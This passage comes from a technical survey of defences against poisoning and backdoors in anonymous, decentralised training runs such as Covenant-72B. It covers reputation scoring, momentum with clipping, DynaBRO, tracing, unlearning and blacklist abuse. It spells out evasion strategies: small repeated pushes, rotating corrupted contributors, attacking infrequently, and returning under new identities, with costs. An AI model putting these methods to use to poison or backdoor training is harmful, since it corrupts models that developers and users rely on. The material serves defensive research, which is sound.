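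PAPR makes every unmasking public but lets the authority decide what justifies one. VeilFL restricts the grounds for unmasking, at least as long as its committees are honest. PAPR is more flexible because an authority that traced a backdoor to a credential could ask for the owner's name, however late it made the discovery. It could also ask for the name of someone who had done nothing wrong. The public would see the request but could not undo the disclosure.

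A hidden committee is also harder to rely on than a fixed one. Nilsson and Kron (2021), in *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice*, built a version of PAPR and used it for pseudonymous bitcoin payments, where an administrator could unmask a suspected money launderer. They found that the system's settings largely determined how long an unmasking took and how many could happen before later ones began to fail. In an open training run, committee members might also leave before anyone needed their shares.

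## Why detecting poisoners often depends on their history

WhiteCloak and VeilFL punish faults that can be established automatically within a single round. Many other detectors, such as SENTINEL and CHORUS, need more than one round and must recognise a contributor they flagged earlier. If contributors get new pseudonyms every round, a coordinator may see the same weak sign of poisoning a hundred times without knowing that it always came from the same person.

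### How Gauntlet keeps score

Gauntlet, the software that chose which updates went into Covenant-72B, relies heavily on lasting IDs. Lidin and colleagues explain its scoring in their paper on the earlier, smaller run. The validator measures the model's error on a random sample of text, takes a small trial step along one contributor's update, and measures the error again:

score = error before − error after.

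A useful update gets a positive score, but a contributor who works in exactly the same way can get very different scores in two adjacent rounds. The validator also can't test everybody, and in the earlier run it tested five contributors per round. Contributors' rankings within a round were more consistent than their scores. Gauntlet therefore treats each round's tests as a match and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Each match moves a contributor's rating up or down.

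Gauntlet keeps a second number for the check against copying. The validator records +1 if an update scores better on the contributor's assigned data than on other data and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. People who train on their assigned data should end up above zero, and those who ignore it near zero. Checks that need less compute cover more contributors each round. If an update is late, has the wrong format or comes from an outdated copy of the model, the validator multiplies the running average by 0.75, so four failures in a row leave less than a third of it.

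A contributor's overall score is its rating multiplied by its running average, and only updates from the top-scoring group go into the model. The validator runs the checks that take little compute on everyone in this group, so a member whose machine breaks down soon loses its place.

| Step | If contributors change pseudonym every round |
|---|---|
| Error before and after one update | Still works |
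| Checks of time, format and model copy | Still work, but penalties cannot build up |
| One comparison of assigned and other data | Still works if each round's pseudonyms get their own data |
| Running average of these comparisons | Lost |
| OpenSkill rating | Lost |
| Choice of the top group | Has to rely on the current round's scores |

A coordinator could partly make up for this by testing all 24 or so updates in every round, which takes about five times as much work as testing five. Lidin and colleagues report that the ranking within a single round matched the quality of the contributions well. Even without a memory, Gauntlet would therefore still detect an update that did obvious damage.

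A coordinator that couldn't link updates to contributors would be much worse at interpreting weak signals. Suppose that honest contributors pass 70% of tests of whether they trained on their assigned data, and copiers pass 50%. A coordinator that relies on a single test wrongly accuses 30% of honest contributors and clears half of the copiers. If it instead runs 100 tests on each contributor and requires at least 60 passes, it wrongly accuses only about 1% of honest contributors and clears about 3% of copiers. With one test every five rounds, 100 tests take 500 rounds, or about a week at Covenant-72B's pace, and the coordinator has to know throughout which contributor each test belongs to.

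Other recent defences also track each contributor's history. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), a contributor's reputation is a running average that grows when a filter accepts its updates. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) argue that filters that ignore earlier rounds miss attackers who behave well for a while before attacking. They also designed an attack that mixes an honest update with a constant push in the wrong direction, too small to notice in any one round.

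*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) describes a coordinator that looks for sudden changes by comparing each contributor's model with the one they sent in the previous round and with the last shared model. If either comparison looks odd, the coordinator removes outliers. In an anonymous run, it could still compare each model with the shared one and remove outliers, but it couldn't tell which earlier model came from the same contributor.

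### Small pushes in the same direction

Attackers who push a parameter in the same direction every round can evade any rule that judges each round on its own. Suppose one parameter already has its best value, 0. Each round, twenty honest contributors send updates that scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because they train on different examples. Five attackers always send about −1. About three of the twenty honest updates will also be −1 or lower, so the attackers' values don't stand out.

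The average update is now −0.2 instead of 0. Taking the median, a popular defence against extreme values, is slightly worse, giving about −0.32. With averaging, the parameter keeps drifting until the honest updates balance the poisoned ones. If honest updates correct 5% of the distance back to 0, the drift stops at −5, where twenty honest updates of 0.25 balance five poisoned updates of −1. If they correct only 1%, it stops at −25.

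With lasting IDs, the attackers are easy to find. After 100 rounds, honest contributors' averages differ from each other by about 0.1, and the attackers' averages differ from the honest ones by at least 1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that the coordinator can't make up for a lack of IDs by storing every update and analysing them all together. Their proof compares two situations that look identical without IDs. Here is a version with 100 contributors, in which about five updates per round push a parameter up by 20 and the rest leave it unchanged.

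In the first situation, everyone is honest. One in twenty batches of training data contains Finnish, and whoever draws it sends a 20, so the parameter should move up. In the second, no batch contains Finnish and thirty attackers take turns sending the 20s, so the parameter should stay where it is.

If the coordinator knows who sent what, sixty rounds are plenty to tell the two apart. In the first situation, each of the 100 contributors will have sent about three 20s. In the second, the thirty attackers will have sent about ten each and the other seventy none at all. With fresh pseudonyms, the coordinator has sixty rounds with about five 20s in each, whichever situation it is in. (The attackers need thirty members to send five 20s because the number of Finnish batches varies, and they must be able to imitate an unusually high one.)

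Karimireddy and colleagues call a training method permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the contributors' gradients separately in every round. This includes every method that looks only at the current round, such as taking the median. For any permutation-invariant method, they show that there is a training problem on which

expected error − lowest possible error ≥ c · δσ² / μ.

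Here δ is the fraction of attackers, σ² is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, μ describes how steeply the error rises around the best parameters, and c is a constant. The right side does not depend on the number of rounds, so training for longer doesn't help.

### What the theorem leaves open

A coordinator that receives one unlinkable gradient per contributor per round can use only permutation-invariant methods. The theorem is too narrow to show that unlinkability makes robust training impossible.

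The proof applies only if a run of t rounds has at least 4(1 + log t) attackers. For 1,000 rounds this is 32, which is more than the total number of active contributors in a typical round of Covenant-72B. The proof therefore doesn't cover such a small run, but that doesn't make the run safe, since five attackers did damage in the drift example.

The lower limit on the error also shrinks when honest gradients are less noisy. If contributors average their gradients over four times as many examples, σ² and the limit both fall to a quarter. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that bringing the limit close to zero this way would require the number of examples per round to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a run ten times as long would need a hundred times the computing.

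The theorem also assumes that the coordinator has only the gradients it receives, whereas Gauntlet's validator has its own training text and could check whether any of it is in Finnish. The theorem is about reaching the lowest possible error, and a model with a backdoor may also reach it. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

### Letting the message carry the history

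Karimireddy and colleagues get around the limit set by their own theorem by having contributors send momentum, a running average of their gradients, instead of only their latest gradient. Each message then summarises its sender's past gradients, so the coordinator doesn't need to keep a record of any contributor.

In the drift example, momentum with b = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of honest messages from 1 to about 0.23. An attacker that still sends −1 is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. To hide as well as before, it would have to send about −0.23, which would do less than a quarter of the damage. Attackers can lie about their own past, but this gains them little because the defence relies on honest messages being close together.

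The coordinator combines the messages using centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's combined momentum, compares each new message with it, and shortens any difference above a set limit before averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this works with up to 10% attackers. Their bound on the remaining error roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

One experiment trained an image classifier with 25 contributors, five of them attackers who hid small harmful changes in the noise. The attack clearly reduced accuracy under every robust rule tested without momentum, including centred clipping. When momentum was added, centred clipping did almost as well as training without attackers.

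But successive momentum messages from one contributor resemble each other, so a coordinator that can read them can also link them. The more past rounds a message contains, the better the defence works and the easier linking becomes:

| b | Standard deviation of honest messages | Correlation between one contributor's successive messages | Correlation 20 rounds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
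| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Secure aggregation can hide the messages from the coordinator, but then the comparison has to happen inside the secure protocol. This is easier for centred clipping than for most robust rules, because the previous round's combined momentum is public. Contributors can clip their own differences from it and prove that the hidden result is within the limit. This is a norm bound like those in RoFL and ACORN, but it applies to the distance from the last combined momentum and can be much tighter.

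*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) combines client momentum and centred clipping with privacy noise. In the basic version, contributors trust the coordinator to read their messages. A second version, DP-BREM+, replaces this trust with secure aggregation and checks on the hidden inputs, and contributors generate the noise jointly. Gu and colleagues designed the method for groups of at most a few hundred organisations, such as hospitals, and tested it on small image datasets.

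Detection is also harder when contributors take part irregularly. A newcomer has no past gradients to average, so its first messages are as noisy as ordinary gradients and may look suspicious. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that if only some contributors take part in each round, attackers will occasionally be in the majority even though they are a minority overall. For example, if a round has ten places and each has a 20% chance of going to an attacker, attackers will hold at least six places in about six of every 1,000 rounds. A coordinator that recognised its contributors could include the absent ones' last messages in the comparison, but it can't do this if messages are unlinkable.

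### When the attackers keep changing

Momentum also relies on honest contributors having always been honest. If an attacker controlled a contributor last week, that contributor's running average may still contain poisoned updates.

Dorfman and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. It corrupts some contributors for a while, releases them, and moves on to others. With b = 0.99, a released contributor's message still contains 82% of the planted bias after twenty honest rounds. By switching victims at the right times, the attacker can push every contributor's average in the same direction at once, leaving no clean majority to compare with. The number of switches needed is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a run a hundred times as long needs only ten times as many.

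One experiment used 17 contributors to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. Eight were malicious at any time, and a new set of eight was picked at regular intervals. Momentum with b = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, but with b = 0.9 it still worked well when the set changed every 20. As a rule of thumb, momentum averages over about 1/(1 − b) rounds, which is 100 for b = 0.99 and 10 for b = 0.9. The results fit the idea that it works poorly when the attackers change about that often.

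Changing pseudonyms doesn't by itself create this situation, because Ana's running average stays on her own computer whether the coordinator knows her as 71 or 05. Taking turns doesn't help a fixed group of attackers either. The proof can count anyone who ever misbehaves as an attacker throughout, so it still applies as long as the whole group is small enough.

Sharing a credential is riskier when the running average is shared with it. If Ana lends Ben her credential for a day and then resumes her own running average, his poisoned updates do harm only on that day. If the average is stored with the credential and each user continues from where the last one stopped, Ana will keep sending part of Ben's poison after she gets the credential back. A hospital that has repaired a hacked server is in the same position. Both should start a new average, although their messages will be noisier for a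 while.

Lending IDs also undermines the coordinator's records. An attacker who borrows or buys an ID with a high Gauntlet rating would start with that rating, unless the coordinator noticed the change of user and reset the rating.

### A defence that fits into one round

Dorfman and colleagues didn't design their remedy, DynaBRO, for anonymous training, but it may suit such training better than momentum because it collects the necessary history within a single round.

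At the start of each round, the coordinator draws a random number J, which is 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Every contributor computes 2ᴶ gradients from different examples without changing the model in between. The coordinator then makes three estimates, using one gradient from each contributor, half of them, and all of them. For each estimate, it averages every contributor's gradients and combines the averages with a robust rule such as the median. Finally it calculates

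estimate from one + 2ᴶ × (estimate from all − estimate from half).

The last part corrects for the bias that attackers can hide in the noise of a single gradient. The correction is rough in any one round, but over many rounds it removes nearly all the bias.

Each round uses only messages from that round, so the coordinator can group each contributor's gradients using only a pseudonym that lasts for the round. According to Dorfman and colleagues, the attackers can be different people in every round without weakening the guarantee, provided they are always a minority and don't change during a round. An additional filter handles a limited number of changes within rounds. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it assumes each contributor sends only one gradient per round.

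DynaBRO requires more computing. In a run of 1,000 rounds, a contributor would compute about ten gradients per round on average, but about two of the rounds would require 512 each. The guarantee also assumes that everyone draws from the same data, and the experiments used small image classifiers with at most 25 contributors. Covenant-72B's contributors changed their copy of the model 30 times before sending an update, so DynaBRO would need some adaptation to work there. But it shows that a coordinator can defend against small, repeated pushes without linking anyone's updates across rounds.

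### A score that only its owner knows

DynaBRO can't replace checks like Gauntlet's test for copying, which need many results about the same contributor. Contributors could keep those results themselves. BLACR and zk-promises already let users prove that their score is good enough without revealing it, and a training run could do the same with a running average of a contributor's results.

Suppose in round 8 the coordinator tests the update from pseudonym 27 and signs a note giving it +1. Pseudonym 27 is Ana, whose private average so far is 0.50. She changes it to 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. In round 9 she appears as pseudonym 88 and proves in zero knowledge that she has updated her record correctly and that her average is above a limit, say 0.30. The coordinator learns that 88 has a good enough record, but not that 88 and 27 are the same person. The proof must also show that she hasn't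 left out any bad results.

This would preserve the test for copying, but not all of Gauntlet. OpenSkill needs the other players' ratings to update Ana's, and those ratings would be hidden too. Choosing the best 20 contributors would mean comparing hidden scores, so the coordinator might instead draw lots among everyone above the limit. The coordinator would also have to read individual updates to test them, and might then recognise their senders from the content.

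Some recent schemes contain parts of a system for banning poisoners without linking updates to identities. In *FedPoP* (2025), contributors can prove that they helped to train a model without revealing who they are, and nobody can tell whether two proofs came from the same contributor. This adds 0.97 seconds to training with secure aggregation, and making a proof takes 0.06 seconds. But a poisoner could also make a proof, because it shows only that a contributor took part.

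*Low-cost anonymous reputation update for IoT applications* (Shafarenko, 2025) comes closer, though it deals with sensor readings rather than model training. Nobody can link participants' reports to them or to one another, but the system still tracks each participant's reputation level. In a small training run, visible levels could reveal a lot about who sent an update. If 24 contributors were divided equally among three levels, each would be one of only eight people at that level. Contributors would reveal less by proving only that their score is above a single limit, especially if nearly everyone passes.

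*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden quality scores in training, with discouraging results. The coordinator scores each update from 0 to 100 by how closely its direction matches the average of all updates in the round. In one version, the scores are public and rewards depend on them. In the other, contributors prove in zero knowledge that they scored at least 50, and everyone who passes gets the same reward. The second version hides scores from the public but doesn't make contributors anonymous, since they have lasting blockchain addresses and the coordinator knows every score.

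The training task was recognising handwritten digits, with ten of the 30 contributors taking part in each round. Five of the 30 were cheats, who sent zeros, random noise or old updates. The cheats made up 16.67% of the contributors but received 24.51% of the rewards when scores were hidden, compared with 10.27% when scores were public. In the last four rounds of one run, only cheats passed.

One reason is that a pass is worth the same to everybody, however good the update. The other is a flaw in the score itself. Each update is part of the average that the coordinator compares it with, so even random noise partly matches. With ten contributors, its score is about

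100 × length of the noise / (10 × length of the average).

The noise always had a length of about 2.1. Early in training, when the average had a length of 1.73, noise scored 12. As the model improved, honest updates got smaller and the average shrank with them. When the average's length had fallen to 0.42, noise scored 50 and passed. Meanwhile, honest contributors' average score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five.

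The proofs also weren't tied to the score the coordinator had calculated, so a contributor could pick a score of 80 and correctly prove that 80 is more than 50. Sendros and colleagues suggest having the coordinator sign each score together with the round and the contributor's address. An anonymous system could use the round pseudonym instead of the address.

They also plan to add a record of past scores, which would make it harder for persistent noise to pass late in training. The eleven noise scores they list for one run average 46, so a limit of 50 on the long-term average would have kept the noise out, but only just. Honest contributors' averages would have been falling towards the same limit.

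## What a ban cannot undo, and how it can be abused

A bad score or a blacklist entry affects only a contributor's future updates. It doesn't remove their earlier updates from the model, and if updates are unlinkable, the coordinator can't identify which ones were theirs.

### Two hundred updates that nobody can find

Suppose Ben poisons a run like Covenant-72B in rounds 1 to 200, using a new pseudonym each round. In round 201 he sends an update that is too large, and the coordinator puts its ticket on a blacklist like BLAC's, which bars him from round 202 on. But with about 17 updates averaged per round, the model already contains about 3,400 updates from the first 200 rounds, and 200 of them are Ben's. Even if the coordinator has kept every update and ticket, it may be unable to tell which ones are his.

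This follows from the privacy guarantee. Suppose a program could use Ben's ticket from round 201 to find his earlier updates without anyone's help. His ticket has the same form as an honest contributor's, so the coordinator could also run the program on Ana's ticket and find hers. The coordinator would then win the unlinkability game every time, which the guarantee rules out.

The blacklist stops Ben's later updates only because he has to do a calculation with his own secret and can't complete it. Honest contributors could do the same calculation for their old updates, proving separately for each old ticket that it is theirs and that the one from round 201 isn't. This is BLAC's usual proof with an old ticket in place of a new one. The unclaimed updates would be Ben's and those of people who have since left. If a quarter of the 3,200 honest updates came from people who had left, 800 of them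 would remain under suspicion along with Ben's 200.

The method is also dangerous because the coordinator could make the same request about one of Ana's tickets. If everyone else complied, they would expose her whole history. Contributors should therefore ask for evidence of a fault before they help.

### Going back to an earlier model

The coordinator can avoid the search by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the attack, and training again without Ben. The amount of training lost depends on how long the attack went unnoticed. In this example, only the starting model is clean, so everyone loses 200 rounds, or about 70 hours of work, and 94% of the discarded updates are honest.

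Normally, the coordinator wouldn't know when the attack began. If it knew a backdoor's trigger, it could test saved copies of the model and halve the range with each test, which takes about eight tests for 200 copies. But the backdoor that Biswas and colleagues studied hardly showed for twelve rounds, so the last copy that passes the test may already contain poison, and the coordinator would have to go back further to be safe.

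Retraining after Ben is banned keeps all his poisoned examples out of the new run, including those nobody identified, because they are on his own computer. A developer who holds all the data in one big dataset has to find the bad examples to remove them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images in most of their tests. Even when 80% of the manipulated images were known, retraining without those known images failed to remove the harm.

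Their result does apply to Ben's accomplices. If he was one of five equally active attackers and the other four are still in the run, retraining brings back 80% of the poison.

### Removing poison without starting again

Even if the coordinator could find Ben's 200 updates, subtracting them wouldn't restore the model, because later honest updates were computed on a model that already included them. Suppose a parameter should be 0 and Ben pushes it to 1. Honest contributors then pull it back to 0.5. Subtracting Ben's 1 now leaves it at −0.5, as far from 0 as it was before the subtraction.

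Methods that try to remove part of a model's training without repeating the rest are known as machine unlearning. In one of them, FAUN, the coordinator needs only each known offender's last ten updates and a small clean dataset. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, average the ten updates, adjust the result to make it as harmful as possible on the clean data, and push the model the opposite way. They do this for ten rounds while honest contributors continue training, followed by 40 ordinary rounds. (With gradients as the paper defines them, its formula would push the model further in the attackers' direction, so the sign is probably a slip.)

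In a test with 20 contributors, six of them attackers, FAUN cut a backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits from 99.8% to 0.5%. It took 124 seconds, compared with 406 for retraining. Two of the three older methods tested took longer than retraining. *FedCARE* (2026) reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0%, but two of the methods compared with it left the rate above 25%.

In a broader test, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) evaluated eight methods using a complete list of the poisoned examples. None removed the effects of every type of attack. Some of the attacks were subtler than a visible trigger. Goel and colleagues found one method that removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples were known, but it noticeably lowered the model's overall accuracy and failed completely on mislabelled images.

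In Ben's case, FAUN would have one known update to work with instead of ten. With secure aggregation it would have none.

### Tracing a backdoor to its sender

So far, Ben gave himself away with an oversized update. A more careful attacker may go unnoticed until someone uses the finished model and gets a strange answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from one such answer. Their system, FLForensics, saves the shared model and every contributor's update at regular intervals, by default every tenth round. Later it calculates a score for each contributor:

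score = −Σ αₜ · (∇ℓₜ · gₜ).

Here gₜ is the contributor's update in saved round t and αₜ is the step size. ℓₜ is small when the model gives the attacker's answer, and its gradient ∇ℓₜ shows which changes to the parameters would increase ℓₜ. If the gradient is (−2, 1) and the update is (3, −1), their dot product is −6 − 1 = −7. With a step size of 1, this adds 7 to the score, because the update pushed the model towards the attacker's answer.

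Honest contributors can score highly too. Someone with many pictures of cats makes the model more likely to answer "cat" to anything. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. The contributor with the cat pictures scores highly on both, while an attacker scores highly mainly on the input with the trigger.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five small datasets, with a fifth of the contributors malicious. It classified 95% to 100% of contributors correctly, and made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. In the worst cases it wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest contributors or missed 12.5% of attackers. In one test it missed a tenth of the attackers, but retraining without the ones it caught reduced the backdoor's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

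Attackers can make themselves harder to trace by attacking less often. When each attacked in a random fifth of rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues argue that such attacks are also less effective, but this one still worked 20% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker if the model is widely used. FLForensics doesn't work on attacks that only make the model worse, because there is no particular wrong answer to trace.

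The saved data took 3 to 22 GB. For Covenant-72B, saving every tenth round out of 200 would take about 680 GB for the averaged updates and 2,880 GB for the models, at two bytes per parameter. That is a manageable amount of storage, but Jia and colleagues concede that the archive adds a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

FLForensics would only partly work if updates were unlinkable. The coordinator could still score each saved update and blacklist the ticket of a suspicious one, but it couldn't add up one contributor's scores. FLForensics still classified 97% of contributors correctly with only ten saved rounds, so a full history may not be necessary.

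Ordinary secure aggregation would leave FLForensics only the total for each round, with no individual updates to score. VeilFL's two aggregators could still score individual updates if they kept their shares. Suppose the update (3, −1) is split into the shares (10, 4) and (−7, −5). One aggregator multiplies its share by the gradient (−2, 1) and gets −16, and the other gets 9. These add up to −7, the same product as before, without either aggregator seeing the update. Each such test reveals one number about the update, so the aggregators would have to limit how many they ran.

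### Making one contributor's past traceable

A run could instead be designed so that somebody can find an offender's past signatures. With ordinary group signatures, the manager would have to open every signature in the run to find Ben's, which would identify everyone. In *Traceable Signatures*, Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung avoid this by giving each member a separate tracing key. The manager opens the signature from round 201, sees that it is Ben's, and releases his key. Helpers can then use the key to check all the stored signatures for Ben's in parallel.

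The test resembles a check of BLAC tickets. Suppose Ben's tracing key is 7 and the stored signatures contain the pairs (5, 17), (10, 14) and (5, 10). A helper raises the first number in each pair to the 7th power mod 23 and gets 17, 14 and 17. The first two results match the second numbers in their pairs, so those pairs are Ben's. The third doesn't match, and the helper learns only that the pair isn't Ben's. The helper can't sign in Ben's name with the tracing key alone.

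Ana has to trust the manager not to release her key as well. Kiayias and colleagues define security so that even a dishonest manager can't frame her, but their definition of anonymity assumes that the manager's secret key is safe. A released key can't be taken back. Ben's key also traces his later signatures, so publishing it amounts to a ban. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (2025) presents a version based on mathematics that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

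VeilFL's updates already carry a sealed record, the tracing pair. The committee is not allowed to open the pairs of accepted updates, but it could test each one against Ben's handle, 8, without opening it. In the earlier example, Ben's accepted update had the pair (6, 12) and the committee's key was 2. Dividing 12 by 8 gives 13 mod 23, and raising 6 to the power of the key also gives 13, so the pair is Ben's.

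If Ana's pair is (4, 12), the same calculation gives 13 divided by 16, which is 8. As in BLAC's proof, the members would raise this number to a secret random power and publish only the result. That would show that the pair isn't Ben's and reveal nothing else about Ana. The aggregators could then add up their shares of Ben's last ten updates and reveal only the total, which is all FAUN needs from him. Mishra and colleagues don't propose this, and it would need a new rule and a new security proof.

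A simpler option is to let pseudonyms last for a day, or about 68 rounds. Round 201 falls in the window from round 137 to 204, so the coordinator would find 64 of Ben's 200 earlier updates. But everyone's updates would be linkable within the day, even if nobody misbehaved, whereas a ban in Nymble links only later visits.

| Way out | What happens to Ben's 200 updates | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint and retraining | All disappear if the checkpoint is old enough | Up to 70 hours of everyone's work |
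| Help from honest contributors | All become suspects, along with those of people who have left | The same request could expose an innocent person |
| Pseudonyms that last a day | The coordinator finds 64 | Everyone's updates are linkable within a day |
| Traceable signatures | The manager's helpers find all 200 | The manager can trace anyone |
| Sealed records | The committee finds all 200 | Enough dishonest members can trace anyone |

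### Blacklisting the innocent to see who disappears

Any method of finding Ben's past updates could also be used against Ana, and so could the blacklist. Suppose 24 contributors attend every round and the coordinator wants to know whether the same person sent two updates, one in round 150 and one in round 200. It puts the tickets from both updates on the blacklist for one round. If 23 valid proofs arrive, one person sent both updates, and if 22 arrive, two people did. The coordinator can then remove the entries and test another pair.

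The coordinator doesn't have to break any cryptography or see anyone's internet address. Random absences would blur the count, but the coordinator could repeat the test. Ana can't protect herself by checking the blacklist first, because the coordinator learns from her absence. The usual definitions don't rule this out. For example, WhiteCloak, by Lu and colleagues, promises only that an honest server will admit honest contributors who aren't on the list.

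A public log would show when entries are added and removed, which might deter a coordinator that cares about its reputation. Requiring evidence that anyone can check would prevent the attack altogether for some faults, such as duplicates in VeilFL. VeilFL's rejections rely instead on shared control, since both aggregators would have to lie. A suspicion from a statistical detector is harder to check, especially if the update is secret.

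An appeal can get Ana back into the run, but by then the coordinator has counted the proofs. Chaum's delay before a penalty takes effect would let her appeal first, but a one-day delay could also let a real poisoner send 68 more updates. The appeal should also be anonymous. Traceable signatures let a member prove that one signature is theirs without exposing their others, and Ana could send that proof through a mixnet without giving her name.

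### Different lists for different people

A dishonest coordinator could also give each contributor a different blacklist. Suppose 24 people download the list from their usual internet addresses and send their updates through a mixnet. The coordinator adds a different invented entry to each person's list. Every proof has to refer to a particular list, so the coordinator can match each update with the address that downloaded that list. The invented entries don't ban anyone, so contributors have no reason to appeal.

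A public log solves this problem if everyone sees the same log. VeilFL's aggregators already sign one description of each round, and in a run with a blacklist, that description could include a hash of the list. Contributors would refuse any list that didn't match the hash. VeilFL's design assumes the log is honest. In practice, contributors or independent observers would have to compare what they saw. Shared control also helps if several parties must sign the hash and at least one of them refuses to sign two versions.

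### Rules that exclude an unwanted group

A coordinator could deliberately exclude contributors who train on Finnish text without inventing any faults. It could ban anyone whose updates fail to improve the model on a test set with no Finnish in it, or use a detector that flags unusual updates as suspicious. The log would be correct and the evidence genuine, and an appeal would fail because repeating the test would give the same result.

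A size limit is less useful for this purpose because contributors who know the limit can shrink their updates to fit. They would stay in the run but have less influence. VeilFL's aggregators can change the limit without resetting anyone's faults, so a contributor with two old faults could be named after one more fault under a stricter limit.

Anonymity makes this kind of discrimination hard to prove. The log might show forty bans without showing that thirty of them were against Finnish contributors. Those contributors could prove which bans were theirs, but only by giving up some of their privacy.

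Public logs still help by showing when a rule changed, and advance notice would give people time to object or leave. An appeal helps only if whoever hears it can overturn the rule as well as check the calculation. Shared control is the most direct protection if the affected group has a say in the rules and the other parties don't all want to exclude that group.

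## Stopping a banned contributor from returning under a new name

An anonymous blacklist bans the secret number in a contributor's credential. A banned contributor who gets a second credential with a different number passes every proof and looks like any other newcomer. Only the issuer can prevent this, by refusing to give the same person another credential.

### Why somebody has to vouch for newcomers

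Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that strangers on a large network can't convincingly show that they are different parties unless a central authority vouches for them. The argument holds even if every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can break the cryptography, and attackers can't flood the network. It assumes that participants know each other only through messages, and that an identity is something like a public key, which anyone can make.

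Without an authority, the coordinator could test newcomers itself, using a task that one party could not do twice in the time allowed. In the puzzle Douceur suggests, the coordinator sends each newcomer a different random number y, and the newcomer has to find numbers x and z such that the hash of x, y and z ends in a set number of zeros. The coordinator can check an answer by computing one hash, although finding it takes many guesses. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest contributor can solve ten puzzles in time and pass as ten contributors.

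The coordinator must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. This weakness is enough for Ben to return after a ban, which takes away his credential but not his computer. He can pass the same test tomorrow under a new name.

Letting existing contributors vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If three contributors' support is enough to admit a new one, an attacker with three accepted identities can bring in any number of others.

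Douceur concludes that a system without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. Covenant-72B could not have met the first two conditions, because contributors came and went throughout the run and some brought more hardware than others. Systems that recognise machines by their internet addresses or built-in hardware keys rely implicitly on an authority, which is whoever assigns the addresses or makes the chips.

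An appointed authority must still make sure that each party gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to do this, and that in practice somebody has to check manually or in person.

### What a poisoned update costs

No check is perfect, so it helps to ask what a new identity costs Ben and how much damage he can do with it before he loses it. Suppose the coordinator detects and rejects each poisoned update with probability p, independently of the others, and bans a contributor at the qth fault. Ben sends 1/p updates on average for each one that the coordinator detects, so 1/p − 1, or (1 − p)/p, get through. By the time of the ban, the average number of undetected updates is

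q(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.1 and q = 3, this is 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27. If a new identity costs $30, each poisoned update that the coordinator accepts costs Ben $30 / 27, or about $1.11.

| Chance of detection, p | Faults before a ban, q | Price of an identity | Undetected updates | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | $30 | 27 | $1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | $30 | 9 | $3.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | $30 | 3 | $10.00 |
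| 0.1 | 3 | $300 | 27 | $11.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $300 | 1 | $300.00 |
| 0.01 | 3 | $300 | 297 | $1.01 |

The cost of each accepted update is proportional to the price of an identity and inversely proportional to q, the number of faults that triggers a ban. Banning at the first fault instead of the third triples the cost, but the coordinator also bans more honest contributors by mistake. Improving detection has a larger effect when detection is already good. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the cost by 2.25, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by nine.

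These are not large sums for a determined attacker. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a lone attacker needed 75 rounds before a backdoor for rare inputs worked half the time. At 30 rounds per identity, Ben would need three identities, which would cost $90. If the coordinator cannot detect his updates at all, he never needs a second identity, so its price makes no difference.

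Slow detection also helps Ben. If the coordinator needs twelve rounds to discover each fault, the bad updates are already in the model by then, and Ben keeps submitting more in the meantime. He gets 42 updates into the model instead of 27, at 71 cents each.

In a run like Covenant-72B, though, Ben's biggest expense would be computing. Suppose a B200, the Nvidia GPU that contributors used, rents for $4 an hour. Each update takes eight of them twenty minutes, which costs about $10.70, so the 30 updates Ben sends under one identity cost about $320. A $30 identity adds less than a tenth to that cost. He could save the $320 by sending made-up numbers, but they would be much easier to detect.

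### Checking who contributors are

Hospitals are a favourable case for an issuer because public authorities already license them. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated ten hospitals training a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. An attacker added up to fifteen fake hospitals. They scored the model by the chance that it rated a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

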